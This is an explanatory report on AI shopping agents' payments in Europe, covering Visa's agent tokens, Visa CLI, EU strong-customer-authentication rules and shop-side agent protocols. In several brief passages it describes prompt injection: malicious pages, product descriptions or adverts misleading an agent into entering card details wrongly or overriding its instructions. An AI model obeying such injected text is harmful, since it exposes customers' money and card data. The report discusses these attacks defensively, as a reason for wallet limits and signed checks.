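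Typing a stored card number into a checkout page is the easiest method to introduce, because neither the shop nor the bank has to join a program. Agentcard, which stores cards for agents to use, advertises that its vault works with every card network and with consumer, commercial and prepaid cards from any country. However, the purchase looks ordinary to the bank, so the bank cannot apply special rules to it. A malicious web page might also trick the agent into entering the number in the wrong place, an attack known as prompt injection. A vault can reduce this risk by filling in the form without showing the number to the AI model, but whoever runs the checkout page still gets the real number.

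Single-use virtual cards keep most of this convenience. Glama's directory *Best Visa MCP Servers* lists a tool that issues them for agents to use at existing shops without revealing the customer's real card. For the 89-złoty book, the issuer could create a card with a 90-złoty limit that stops working after the purchase. The drawback is that another card program may come between the customer and their usual bank. PKO Bank Polski might then see only a transfer to the virtual card provider, and not that the customer bought a book from Empik.

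An agent-specific token takes more work because of the registration, certification and passkeys, and not every card qualifies. But the customer keeps their own card and bank, and Visa can refuse a payment that does not match the request. Visa is trying to make the connection easier with a single integration, Intelligent Commerce Connect. The Paypers reports that it also supports non-Visa cards and was still in a pilot.

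With agent-specific tokens, a thief would gain more from the agent company's systems than from any one token. A thief who controlled those systems, including the agent's signing key, might be able to request credentials under instructions that customers had already confirmed. The amount and expiry of each instruction would limit the damage, and new instructions should require a customer's passkey. The risk of such a takeover is a good reason to make instructions expire quickly, even if the customer is in no hurry.

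The word "token" can mean a login credential as well as a substitute card number. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* uses an access token, which is a login credential that represents one customer. A thief who copied it could try to act as that customer in the wallet, so a company that protects its payment tokens but leaves access tokens in a log file has missed an important risk.

### A wallet the agent controls: Visa CLI

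Visa CLI (command-line interface) is an experimental wallet from Visa Crypto Labs, Visa's cryptocurrency unit. People or software operate it with typed commands. The first version let agents make card payments in March 2026, according to The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* (2026). The Defiant noted that this version needed no account funded in advance.

In the version that Visa announced on 22 November, the Visa card now verifies who is behind the agent but does not pay for what the agent buys (Faisal, 2026, *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins*). The owner enters the card details and confirms a one-time code with their bank. Visa then adds the agent's public signing key to a directory, where businesses can check that a request comes from a registered agent.

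The money is in OUSD, a stablecoin, or digital currency designed to keep the value of a dollar. Only the owner can add or withdraw funds. One account can hold up to 25 agents, each with its own signing key and spending limits. Agents can also earn OUSD by doing jobs such as making short video advertisements. The day after the launch, CoinLab's *Visa launches AI agent wallet paying out in OUSD* (2026) counted more than 25 open jobs on Taskmarket, the first marketplace, each paying 10 to 50 OUSD.

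The wallet suits small payments between programs. An agent might need a thousand small pieces of data, and asking its owner to approve each purchase with a fingerprint would be impractical. The wallet uses the Machine Payments Protocol, in which an agent requests something, such as a piece of data, and the seller's system replies with a price. The agent authorises the payment in the same exchange and the seller delivers, with no browser or checkout page.

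The cardholder's bank takes part in the identity check at the start. Unlike with an agent-specific token, however, it cannot see or refuse the later OUSD payments, because they do not use the card. The wallet's limits have to control those payments instead. Stablecoin Insider, writing about a similar wallet for the stablecoin USDC, advises builders to set limits in the wallet and not in the agent's written instructions, since prompt injection can override instructions. It also warns that completed USDC payments cannot be reversed.

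A thief who stole an agent's signing key could not withdraw the balance directly or charge the owner's card, but he could set up a service and use the key to pay himself for it, up to the limit. Circle's *How-to* on spending policies for its own agent wallets describes a list of approved recipients, a useful defence that would block even a small payment to an unknown seller. Coinbase keeps the private keys of its agent wallets on its own systems, so an agent can request a payment without holding the key.

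Visa CLI would not help the customer in Poland, because it is open by invitation to US cardholders with eligible personal cards and pays in a currency that an ordinary card checkout does not accept. Visa also told users that its card check is not a full customer identity or sanctions check and does not show how good an agent's work is. Rizhok (2026) reports in *Visa запустила гаманець для ШІ-агентів із перевіркою через банківські картки* that Visa sees its roughly five billion payment credentials as a way to show who authorised an agent and who is responsible for it. A seller would then know whom to pursue after a problem, but would still be unable to judge beforehand whether one was likely.

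### Why a token cannot tell if the product is right

An agent requesting payment credentials must tell Visa the shop and the amount, but the product's name, quantity and web address are optional. Visa may therefore approve a purchase without knowing what the agent is buying.

If the agent orders the Polish translation instead of the English original, the purchase can still pass every check: the agent is registered, the customer has used the right passkey, the price is under the limit, the shop is Empik and the account has enough money.

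Making the product details compulsory would help only a little. The agent supplies them, and an agent that has mistaken the translation for the original may well report that it is buying the original. Many requests also depend on judgement. One example in the guide is a request for black running shoes in size 10.5 with positive ratings, for up to $150. A computer can compare the price with the limit, but someone has to decide which ratings count and whether a shoe with 12 good reviews is better than one with 3,000 mixed ones. Another example is a request for a morning flight from Austin to Chicago on 14 September for no more than $350, and a $340 flight on the wrong day would still be within the price limit.

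The limit means that a wrong book cannot cost the customer more than 100 złoty. The recorded description may also help them afterwards, because it shows that they asked for the English original before the agent chose anything. If the agent wrote only "fantasy novel", the description will be of little use.

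## Getting the buyer's approval under European law

Every purchase in the Polish test needed a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check because of the EU's rule on strong customer authentication (SCA). The rule comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), Directive (EU) 2015/2366, which Poland has written into its Payment Services Act. The directive does not specifically require a fingerprint, and it allows some payments without SCA. Those exceptions largely determine how much an agent could buy on its own in Europe.

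### Two proofs and a code

Article 97 of the directive requires SCA when a customer starts an electronic payment. The bank must obtain at least two proofs of identity from different categories:

- knowledge, something only the customer knows, such as a password
- possession, something only the customer has, such as a phone
- inherence, something the customer is, such as a fingerprint or a face

The proofs must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not automatically get the other.

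The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules. The two proofs together must produce an authentication code that the bank may accept only once and that nobody should be able to forge. Customers rarely see this code, which can be a digital signature that the phone sends in the background.

Online purchases must also meet a requirement called dynamic linking, under which the code is valid only for one exact amount and one payee, both of which the buyer must be able to see. Corbado, which sells passkey software, points out that this protects against phishing and also stops an attacker from altering a payment after the buyer has approved it. The rule also stops an agent from altering an approved payment, even for a good reason.

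### When the price or the shop changes

In an invented example, a customer asks an agent for a particular board game. The agent finds it at Empik for 120 złoty. The customer sees the shop's name and the price, then approves the payment with a fingerprint. This produces a code that is valid only for a payment of 120 złoty to Empik.

Before the agent completes the order, a promotion ends and the price rises to 135 złoty. The approval no longer covers the purchase, so the agent has to show the customer the new total and ask again. It also has to ask again if it finds the game at another shop for 115 złoty, because the payee has changed, even though the customer would probably be glad to save the money.

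Visa can check a purchase against the customer's recorded limits, but an earlier instruction such as "up to 150 złoty, from any reliable shop" does not solve the problem because it does not specify an exact amount or payee.

The technical rules allow some flexibility. If the final price of a card purchase is not yet known, as with groceries sold by weight, the customer can agree to block an exact sum on the card, and the code is then tied to that sum. A customer can also approve a batch of payments to several payees at once, and the code is then tied to the total and the named payees. An agent could therefore assemble a birthday order from three shops and ask for one fingerprint, but it would have to settle on the shops and the total first.

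### How a passkey meets the rule

Visa Payment Passkeys put these requirements into practice roughly as follows:

1. When the customer enrols a card, the phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone, and Visa's server keeps the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Visa uses different keys for each card number.
2. At checkout, the app shows the shop and the amount. Visa's server sends the phone a new piece of data to sign, called a challenge.
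3. The customer unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, a face scan or the phone's code. The phone checks the fingerprint itself and does not send it to Visa.
4. The phone signs the challenge, and Visa checks the signature with the public key.
5. The bank learns the result and decides whether to approve the payment.

The phone that holds the private key counts as proof of possession, the fingerprint as proof of inherence, and the phone's code, if the customer types it in, as proof of knowledge. Biometric Update's *Passkeys can make online payment authentication easier but it's complicated*, a report on a panel with speakers from Mastercard, Visa and Stripe, explains that a passkey based on biometrics needs a second proof from another category.

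Some passkeys can be copied to other devices through the customer's cloud account, which leaves some doubt about possession. Visa's payment passkey works only on the device the customer enrolled, so a valid signature is good evidence that it came from that device.

The European rules also restrict enrolment, because a bank must use SCA to link a customer to a new device remotely. A code sent by text message shows only that somebody has the phone, so a Polish bank would also need another proof, such as a password. This requirement makes the stolen-card attack on enrolment harder.

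Dynamic linking takes extra work because when someone logs in to a website with a passkey, the phone signs only a random challenge. For a payment, the server has to tie the challenge to the amount and the payee, so that the signature can't be used for any other purchase. According to Corbado, banks can already do this on their own websites. On other companies' sites, a method called Secure Payment Confirmation lets the browser show the payment details, but only Chrome and Edge support it. Biometric Update's *Entering the passkey era of identity in payments* reports that Visa has piloted this method, but it is not public whether the Polish test used it.

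Even a correctly linked signature does not prove what was on the screen. The buyer gives a fingerprint through the phone's standard prompt, but the surrounding app displays the price. A malicious app could display 120 złoty and request a signature for 1,200. The Commission's rules require payment firms to protect the displayed information against such tampering. Corbado describes a proposed addition to the passkey standard that would cryptographically prove what the user saw. The problem is more serious with agents, because the company that runs the agent may also produce the summary the buyer relies on.

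On its product page, Visa says that the passkey "helps meet" the SCA requirements. The cautious wording is appropriate because the legal duty falls on banks and other payment firms. PKO Bank Polski could also have met it with, for example, a password and a confirmation in its own app. The passkey's advantage is that the buyer does not have to leave the conversation with the agent.

### Three levels of autonomy

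The three-level scale from the Warsaw presentation divides the work between agent and buyer as follows:

| Level | What the agent does | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| One | Presumably recommends goods only | Places the order and pays |
| Two (the Polish test) | Fills the basket and starts the payment under constant human supervision | Approves each payment |
| Three | Spends a budget alone | Sets the budget beforehand |

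iMagazine writes that the law, and not the technology, keeps the third level in the future. It also makes a narrower claim, that EU rules provide no simple mechanism for an independent agent that freely chooses the payee and the amount. The exemptions from SCA are the best place to test both claims.

### The exemptions an agent might use

Four exemptions in the European Commission's technical rules could apply to consumers' online purchases.

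| Exemption | Main conditions | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Small sums | Up to €30 per payment, with a limit on the total or number of payments since the last SCA | Make a few cheap purchases before the next fingerprint |
| Trusted payees | The customer has put the shop on a list through the bank, using SCA | Choose goods and prices freely at that shop |
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee, with SCA at the start | Repeat a fixed order |
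| Low-risk payments | A low fraud rate, a capped amount and no warning signs | Buy from unfamiliar shops if nothing looks unusual |

All four exemptions permit a payment firm to skip strong customer authentication (SCA), but none gives the customer or the agent a right to avoid it. A bank can still ask for a fingerprint, so there is no guarantee that an agent can complete a purchase while its owner is asleep.

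The limit for small sums is about 127 złoty at an exchange rate of 4.25 złoty to the euro. The bank could have accepted payment for the board game without SCA at 120 złoty, but not at 135. The exemption ends once earlier payments total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which limit the bank applies. Visa required approval for every purchase in the test, so the test was probably stricter than the law for small sums.

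The exemption for trusted payees comes closest to level three. It has no maximum amount, and an agent could choose different goods each time. However, the customer must add each shop through the bank, so the exemption is little use to an agent that compares prices across twenty shops. Banks also have a reason to hesitate, because a thief with the card details might be able to buy from a trusted shop without SCA.

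A standing order for dog food would fit the exemption for recurring payments only as long as the price stayed exactly the same.

The exemption for low-risk payments offers the most freedom, because the shop can be new and the amount can vary. For card payments, the annex to the technical rules sets a cap that depends on the payment firm's fraud rate. A firm can exempt purchases of up to €100 if fraud makes up no more than 0.13 percent of the value of its remote card payments, up to €250 if it makes up no more than 0.06 percent, and up to €500 if it makes up no more than 0.01 percent.

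The firm must also analyse each payment in real time and find no abnormal spending, behaviour or location, and no unusual information about the customer's device or software. An agent that runs in a foreign data centre and orders at three in the morning could fail several of these checks. As the bank recorded more purchases by the same agent, its software might learn to treat them as normal. But if the bank's fraud rate stays too high for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for all payments of that type in the affected price range, which could inconvenience its other customers.

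Regulators can also exempt payment systems from SCA if they are reserved for businesses and provide at least the same level of security. An agent that pays a company's invoices might work within such a system.

### Payments that the shop starts

A shop can also charge a card when the customer is absent. With a streaming subscription, for example, the customer confirms the agreement once and the company collects the money each month. Payment firms call these charges merchant-initiated transactions. They generally need no new SCA, because the shop starts them under a mandate that the customer gave earlier. The amount can vary, whereas payments under the recurring exemption must all be for the same amount.

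PSD2 does not define a merchant-initiated transaction, so there is room to argue that an agent's purchase counts as one. The EU's next set of payment rules includes a definition.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The Payment Services Regulation will replace many of PSD2's rules and apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in November 2025, and national ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to payments writer Matt Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026).

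In early December 2026, the regulation is not yet law. A parliamentary committee backed it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Finologee, a financial technology company, says the regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and most of its rules will apply 21 months later. Even if the EU publishes it before the end of the year, banks will not have to follow most of it until about October 2028. Oleksy expects the first Polish services in 2027, so they will start under PSD2.

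For agents, the most important change may be the definition of merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), Berryman argues that a purchase the customer asked an agent to make will not qualify, because the customer's request triggered the payment. The customer must also give the mandate to the shop, under an agreement between them, but customers who use an agent usually give it to the agent. The new rules also lift strong customer authentication (SCA) only if the payment happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". A technical message can label the payment differently, but that label is only the sender's description. This is one specialist's reading, not a court ruling, but it follows the wording of the rules closely.

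Berryman finds one route that remains open, a standing mandate to the shop itself. One of the two level-three examples from Warsaw could use it. A pet shop could agree with a customer that the shop's own agent will reorder dog food when supplies run low, and then charge the card under that agreement. The other example, an independent agent looking for a cheap flight, would have no such mandate with whichever airline it found. The new rules thus favour agents run by a single shop, the kind that Oleksy already expects to come first in Poland.

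The regulation also limits which purchases can avoid SCA as post or telephone orders. Only orders placed offline will count, according to Berryman's *Chat and app orders are not MOTO* (2026). An order typed into a web chat or an app will not, even if a chat with an agent resembles a telephone order.

Strong customer authentication (SCA) remains a requirement. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, describe clearer exemptions for low-risk payments, trusted payees and small sums. They also describe rules on delegated authentication, in which a bank lets another company carry out the check. Those rules could matter for Visa's passkeys, because Visa runs the server that verifies them.

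Besides checking identity, the customer's bank will also have to monitor a payment for signs of fraud before executing it, under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). Technical standards will build on the customer's payment habits and surroundings. Berryman concludes in *The monitoring you have to prove* (2026) that a passed identity check will not be enough if the bank cannot show that its monitoring ran. An agent may shop at different hours and from different places than its owner, so banks will need a way to distinguish it from a thief, and a reliable label on agents' payments would help.

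### Whether the law is the main obstacle

iMagazine's narrower claim holds up well. No exemption gives an independent agent dependable permission to choose any shop and any price, and the new regulation does not appear to create one. Its broader claim goes too far. The law already leaves room for some purchases without a fingerprint, especially at a single shop, and the technology for the rest is unfinished.

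In September 2026, EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, was still asking for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. One purpose is to let the companies in a payment see what the customer authorised the agent to do. Shops, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Even if the EU abolished SCA, a Polish bank might still be unable to tell whether an agent had kept to its budget. Visa's experimental wallet for US cardholders already lets agents spend within limits without a fingerprint for each payment, but from a separate balance rather than an ordinary card.

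### Approving a basket without checking it

Hałas warned in iMagazine about approvals given in a fraction of a second. He compares them to accepting many pages of terms and conditions, and argues that buyers have only an illusion of control. If he is right, levels two and three differ less in practice than they appear to.

There is good evidence for the habit he describes. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictional social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent missed this and other alarming clauses. People probably look at a shopping basket more carefully, because it is much shorter than a contract and they are about to pay for what is in it.

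A 2008 experiment by AlZomai and colleagues is a closer comparison. Participants used a simulated online bank and received a text message with a confirmation code and the details of a transfer. Some entered the code even though the account number in the message was wrong, and participants missed small changes more often than obvious ones. By analogy, a buyer might notice that an agent had ordered a drone instead of a book but overlook the wrong edition.

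The best reply to Hałas is that even a careless approval limits the damage. Dynamic linking ties the buyer's fingerprint to one sum and one shop, so the agent cannot use it to spend more or to pay somebody else. At level three, by contrast, a mistaken agent could keep buying until it reached its budget.

This reply addresses overspending, but Hałas is also worried about poor choices. SCA offers little help with those, because its rules require showing the buyer the amount and the payee but not the product. Tokarz reports that the Warsaw demonstration also let the buyer check the contents of the basket. Even that check would not reveal a cheaper offer that the agent had missed.

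Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that biometric checks must connect a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. A shopping agent's approval screen could begin with anything that departs from the request, such as "Polish translation; you asked for English", and list the shops the agent searched. It could also make sense to ask for approval less often, because a customer who has to approve every small repeat order may stop reading the prompts, including the one for an expensive mistake.

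During a trial, banks could measure how often buyers notice a wrong item before approving the payment. With the participants' consent, they could put the wrong edition of a book in some of the baskets and count how many buyers refused to pay. The published accounts of the Polish test don't include this figure.

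## Letting an agent into an online shop

Before the buyer can approve a purchase, the agent must reach the shop, find the right product, fill a basket and enter the payment details. Many shops would block it at the first step. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested 555 websites with two kinds of automated visitor that openly identified themselves. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9 percent). Among retail sites, the share was 29 percent. The sites belonged to companies that two payment processors name as clients, so they are not a random sample, and the share in Poland may differ.

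### How an agent identifies itself

Shops have traditionally recognised bots by their internet address and the browser name they report. Neither works well for agents. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, points out that agents run on cloud servers whose addresses change often, and that a browser name is easy to fake. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to prove a visitor is human, blocks legitimate agents as well as other bots.

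Visa's answer is the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it published in October 2025 and developed with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. It uses the same kind of key pair as a passkey, but here the keys belong to the agent and not to the buyer:

1. The company behind the agent registers it with Visa. The company keeps the private key and puts the public key in Visa's directory.
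2. When the agent asks for a page on, say, Empik's site, it signs the request with the private key.
3. Empik, or a company that filters Empik's traffic, finds the public key in the directory and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, Empik can let the agent in. If there is no signature, Empik applies its usual rules for bots.

The signature covers several fields, each with its own purpose.

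| Signed field | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Site and page | The shop's web address and the page the agent wants | Stops anyone from using the signature elsewhere |
| Times | When the agent made the signature and when it expires | Stops anyone from using an old request |
| Nonce | A value the agent uses only once | Stops anyone from sending the same request twice |
| Key and algorithm | Which public key to use, and how | Lets the shop check the signature |
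| Tag | "agent-browser-auth" or "agent-payer-auth" | Separates browsing from paying |

Suppose a criminal copies a signed request for a novel on Empik's site. If he sends it to MegaDron, the check fails because the shop's address is different. If he sends it to Empik again, Empik refuses it because the nonce is already on its list of recent ones. If he waits for Empik to clear the list, the signature will have expired. Mastercard's guide limits a signature's life to eight minutes, so a shop has to keep each nonce for at least that long. A shop with several servers needs one shared list, or a server that has not received the original request could accept the copy.

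The tag lets a shop set different rules for different pages. Empik could open its catalogue to any agent with a valid browsing signature, but accept payment details only with a paying signature. A criminal cannot turn a browsing signature into a paying one by editing the tag, because the signature would no longer match.

A shop does not have to write the checking software itself. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare can check signatures before a request reaches the shop. It also describes a planned ready-made rule that would admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, said in the Visa launch announcement that the aim was "no-code functionality" for shops.

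However, a shop that copied the published examples might block the agents it wanted to admit, so the finished system is worth testing with a real agent. The sample request in Mastercard's guide is valid for an hour, so it would fail the guide's own eight-minute test. The guide's sample code accepts only Visa's two tags, so it would reject Mastercard's own agents, which use a different one. Lohe and Allen show a request from a Visa shopping agent with a general-purpose tag instead of the one their checks require.

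The agent can also send two optional sets of data, one about the customer and one about the payment. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, Visa's customer data includes an identity token that Visa issues, and may include a loyalty number or device details. The agent signs the data with the same key and nonce as the request, so nobody can attach one customer's identity to another visit. Empik could then recognise a regular customer and credit the purchase to a loyalty account. The payment data can include a reference that matches a card the shop already knows, as Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains, but the customer must agree to share it.

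### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that somebody with a registered agent's private key requested the page within the last few minutes. Because Visa approves the agents in its directory, the signature is also evidence that a known company is behind the visit. The shop can therefore distinguish the agent from an anonymous bot using a false name.

Authentication does not show that an AI model is in control. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity. A thief could also use a stolen private key until Visa or the agent's company withdrew it. Shops should therefore keep their limits on how many pages each visitor can open and how many cards each can try.

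By itself, an agent's signature proves only that the agent claims to have the buyer's permission, because the signature is made with the agent's key, not the buyer's. Visa nevertheless tells shops that they can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". Visa's identity token can link the visit to a real customer, but the best evidence of consent is the buyer's passkey, which Visa checks separately.

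The signature also verifies little about the order. In the published examples, it covers the page's address but not what the agent types into the form. It also can't show whether someone has misled the agent. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) notes that existing signed payment methods authenticate the parties without inspecting the content that shops supply. An agent misled by a prompt injection in a product description would still sign its requests correctly.

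A missing signature does not prove that a visitor is hostile, either. Many people run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers without registering them with a card network. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* advises shops to let these agents browse freely and to add checks at checkout, such as a customer login, a purchase limit or 3DS. This suits Europe, because an unregistered agent's card payment will usually need the buyer's confirmation anyway.

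Whether a shop may refuse an agent that a customer has chosen is still in dispute in the United States. Mastercard's playbook cites a March 2026 ruling for Amazon against the AI company Perplexity to support the shop's right to decide. That advice may be out of date. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August an appeals court set aside a retailer's injunction against a shopping agent, apparently in the same case. American rulings do not bind Polish courts, but a Polish shop that wants to exclude agents cannot treat the question as settled.

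### Product data an agent can read

Once inside, the agent has to work out what the shop sells. Some agents read the page's code, some look at screenshots, and others use the labels that screen readers rely on. Many combine these methods.

The most reliable source is a block of structured data in the page's code that gives the product's name, price and availability in a standard format. Mastercard stresses that this data must match the visible page. If the data gives a price of 89 złoty but the page shows 99, an agent may ignore the offer or quote the wrong price. For a book, the shop should also give the language and edition, because an agent that finds only a title and an author cannot reliably tell the English original from the Polish translation.

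The total price is a bigger problem than the product's name. In a separate part of their study, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 online shops and could work out the full cost of a purchase from the published information at only 18. Their main example is a resort whose page listed a nightly rate and a compulsory charge but did not mention tax. After reading the whole page, the agent still could not tell whether the stay was within the customer's budget. The study was a pilot, and it does not show that missing prices cause lost sales or disputes.

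Because of dynamic linking, an agent in Europe needs the exact total before it asks for the buyer's fingerprint. It can often find the total by filling a basket and entering an address, but comparing twenty shops this way would mean filling twenty baskets. A shop could make the comparison much easier by publishing its delivery prices and the order value at which delivery becomes free.

Shop owners can test some of this easily. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* suggests loading a product page without running its scripts, then checking whether the name, price, availability, choice of variants and "add to cart" button are still there. Some agents will not find a price that appears only when the scripts run.

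### Filling the basket and paying

An agent can use the same checkout as a person, but features meant to increase sales can get in its way. A newsletter window may cover the address form, and an offer of a second product may interrupt the order. Mastercard recommends a simpler checkout for agents that leaves out these extras and doesn't require the customer to open an account. It also wants shops to remove advertising from pages for agents, since an advertisement could carry a prompt injection.

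Every button and field needs a clear label in the page's code. These labels also help blind customers who use screen readers, and since June 2025 EU law has required many online shops to make their sites accessible. Shops that have done this properly are already partly ready for agents. Polish shops should take particular care with parcel locker selection, because software may struggle with a map that is easy to use by touch.

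A more direct method is WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft developed. A shop uses it to give the agent functions such as "search products" or "add to cart", so the agent does not have to find the right button on the page. Google released an early preview in its Chrome browser in February 2026, but WebMCP is not yet a finished web standard.

The agent then pays with the token the card network issued for it. According to Mastercard's guide, the token has the same format as a card number, so it fits into the shop's ordinary card form. The agent is not allowed to use a card the customer has saved with the shop, even after logging in to the customer's account, because the bank could not then see that an agent was paying.

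In Polish online checkouts, the card form is often on the payment operator's site rather than the shop's. An agent that moves from Empik's site to a PayU page needs a new signature, since the first is valid only at Empik's address. PayU must also recognise the agent, or its bot defences may block the visit and the sale will fail, however well Empik has prepared. A shop can avoid sending the agent to another site by taking the payment details on its own site or through a programming interface.

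The operator also has to label the payment. The bank can see from the token that an agent is paying, but the shop may not see this in its own records. In IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026), Joachim Brockmann of PayOne, a German acquirer, lists the open questions: how to recognise such payments, authorise them, protect them against fraud and process them for shops. If PayU passed the label on, Empik could compare agents' orders with others, for example to see whether customers returned them more often.

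Shops should also save the terms the agent saw, along with the order number and the agent's key identifier. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that otherwise the agent may have the only record of the terms displayed at the moment of purchase. A shop that changes its prices several times a day would find it hard to work out a month later which price the agent saw.

### Who does the work in Poland

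Visa has not published how the Polish participants divided these tasks. Their ordinary roles suggest the following division.

| Task | Shop with its own software | Shop on a platform such as IdoSell |
|---|---|---|
| Check the agent's signature | The shop or its traffic filter | Mostly the platform |
| Keep prices, editions and stock correct | The shop | The shop |
| Make pages and baskets readable | The shop's developers | Mostly the platform |
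| Recognise the agent on a separate payment page | PayU, Autopay or Przelewy24 | The same operators |
| Accept the token and label the payment | The operator or acquirer | The operator or acquirer, with the platform showing the label |

For a small shop, the platform matters most. If IdoSell changes its standard product page and checkout, many of its clients can benefit without hiring a developer, although IdoSell cannot know that a seller has entered the wrong edition of a book. Payment operators can spread their costs in a similar way, since one change at PayU could serve every shop that uses its payment page.

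Visa's November expansion of Agentic Ready lets shops, acquirers and payment firms test these tasks under real conditions. More detail is available on the Asia-Pacific version, which started the same week. Its participants assess their existing systems, try out live purchases and look for gaps, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026). The tests cover how to identify an agent and how to handle its product searches, checkout and contact with the shop after the purchase.

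Visa is also working in Asia with shop platforms such as SHOPLINE to study how agents find products and build baskets. The reports on the European expansion mainly describe recognizing agents and accepting their payments. A Polish shop that joins should ask whether the tests include its product pages, because an agent can pay without problems and still order the wrong size.

### The alternatives to Visa's protocol

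Several other companies have published methods for purchases by agents. They compete in part, but they also do different jobs.

| Method | Agent's identity | Buyer's consent | Checkout | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Signed requests and Visa's directory | Mostly through Visa's other services | The shop's own | Can carry payment data; Visa issues the token separately |
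| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Signed requests and Mastercard's directory | A separate signed record, Verifiable Intent | The shop's own | Mastercard's token for agents |
| Agent Payments Protocol, AP2 (Google) | Not its main purpose | Signed mandates | The shop signs the basket; another system handles the order | Authorises the payment but does not carry the money |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, ACP (OpenAI and Stripe) | The shop authenticates the agent's platform | Mainly limits on the payment token | A full set of ordering commands | A token for one shop and one checkout |

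Mastercard's Agent Pay is the closest equivalent to Visa's system. Both use Web Bot Auth, a general method for signing automated web requests, so a shop can check both kinds of agent with much the same software, though it must consult two directories and accept different tags. Mastercard reports live purchases in several markets, including Thailand and Latin America. In the autumn of 2026, *terms.txt* (2026) still listed Web Bot Auth as a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

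Google's AP2 is mainly about consent. The agent assembles a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents. The buyer then approves the purchase on a screen that the agent does not control. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes the two signed documents that result, a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate. Older accounts of AP2 use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate". A trusted company sometimes signs a mandate in place of the buyer.

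AP2 would give a shop much better evidence in a dispute than Visa's signature alone. If the signed basket contained "English original, 89 złoty", neither side could easily deny it later. But the signatures, like Visa's checks on a token, could not show that the English original was the right edition. In late 2026 AP2 was being transferred to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, for work on a common standard.

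With OpenAI and Stripe's ACP, the agent's platform manages an order by sending commands to create, change, complete or cancel a checkout, so the agent does not have to fill in a web form. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the shop keeps the authoritative version of the basket. If an agent relies on an outdated price, the shop can reply with the current one. The payment token has a fixed limit, currency and expiry, and works only for one shop and one checkout.

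Google also has a checkout standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Mastercard says that Walmart, Target, Shopify and Etsy have adopted it, and that both UCP and ACP are live with major retailers but still developing. A shop that builds for one chat service takes some risk. In March 2026, one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout and sent buyers back to the shops' own checkouts.

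A shop can combine these methods. For example, it could recognise an agent by its Visa signature, take the order through UCP and accept a card token. AP2's developers publish a guide to using AP2 with UCP, and Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2, UCP and ACP. Verifiable Intent was at version 0.1 when Mastercard wrote its guide, so a shop can't yet count on seeing it in many disputes.

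Combining methods also creates new places for errors. Jiang and colleagues built mathematical models of AP2, ACP and two protocols for payments between programs, then used software to search for sequences of messages that broke a security rule. In 86 cases they found 40 previously undocumented problems. Every step in a purchase could be valid and the result could still differ from what the user had authorised. For instance, a shop must make sure that the user isn't charged twice when an agent repeats a request after a lost connection. The study did not cover Visa's protocol or Agent Pay, so it can't be used to rank them against the others.

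It makes sense for most Polish shops to start with product data and an accessible checkout, because these help with every kind of agent. Mastercard gives similar advice and suggests adding the dedicated ordering protocols later. A shop that plans to offer only its own agent, as Oleksy expects many to do, has even less reason to adopt those protocols early, since it can connect the agent directly to its catalogue.

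### Shops that agents may miss

Sellers also worry about independent agents because, Hałas writes in iMagazine, an agent ignores banners and attractive design and needs only structured product data. A small shop that has spent its budget on beautiful photographs could lose a sale to a competitor with a plainer site but better data.

Hałas overstates this slightly, since some agents do look at screenshots. But his point matters for information that appears only in a picture. If a banner offers free delivery this weekend and the page's code does not mention it, an agent may add 15 złoty for delivery and recommend another shop. The seller can prevent this by also putting the offer in the page's text and product data.

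A shop that an agent never visits is harder to help. The agent may search only a list of partners, or leave out shops where it cannot complete a payment. Hałas warned that the buyer may not notice that a shop is missing. The seller may not notice either, because the shop's records don't include customers who never visited.

The card networks reply that open standards make it cheap to join. Mastercard says its method, which needs no new code, makes buying by agents "accessible to businesses of all sizes". This is plausible for recognising agents, because a shop whose traffic already goes through Cloudflare may only need to change a setting, and a shop on a shared platform may need to do nothing.

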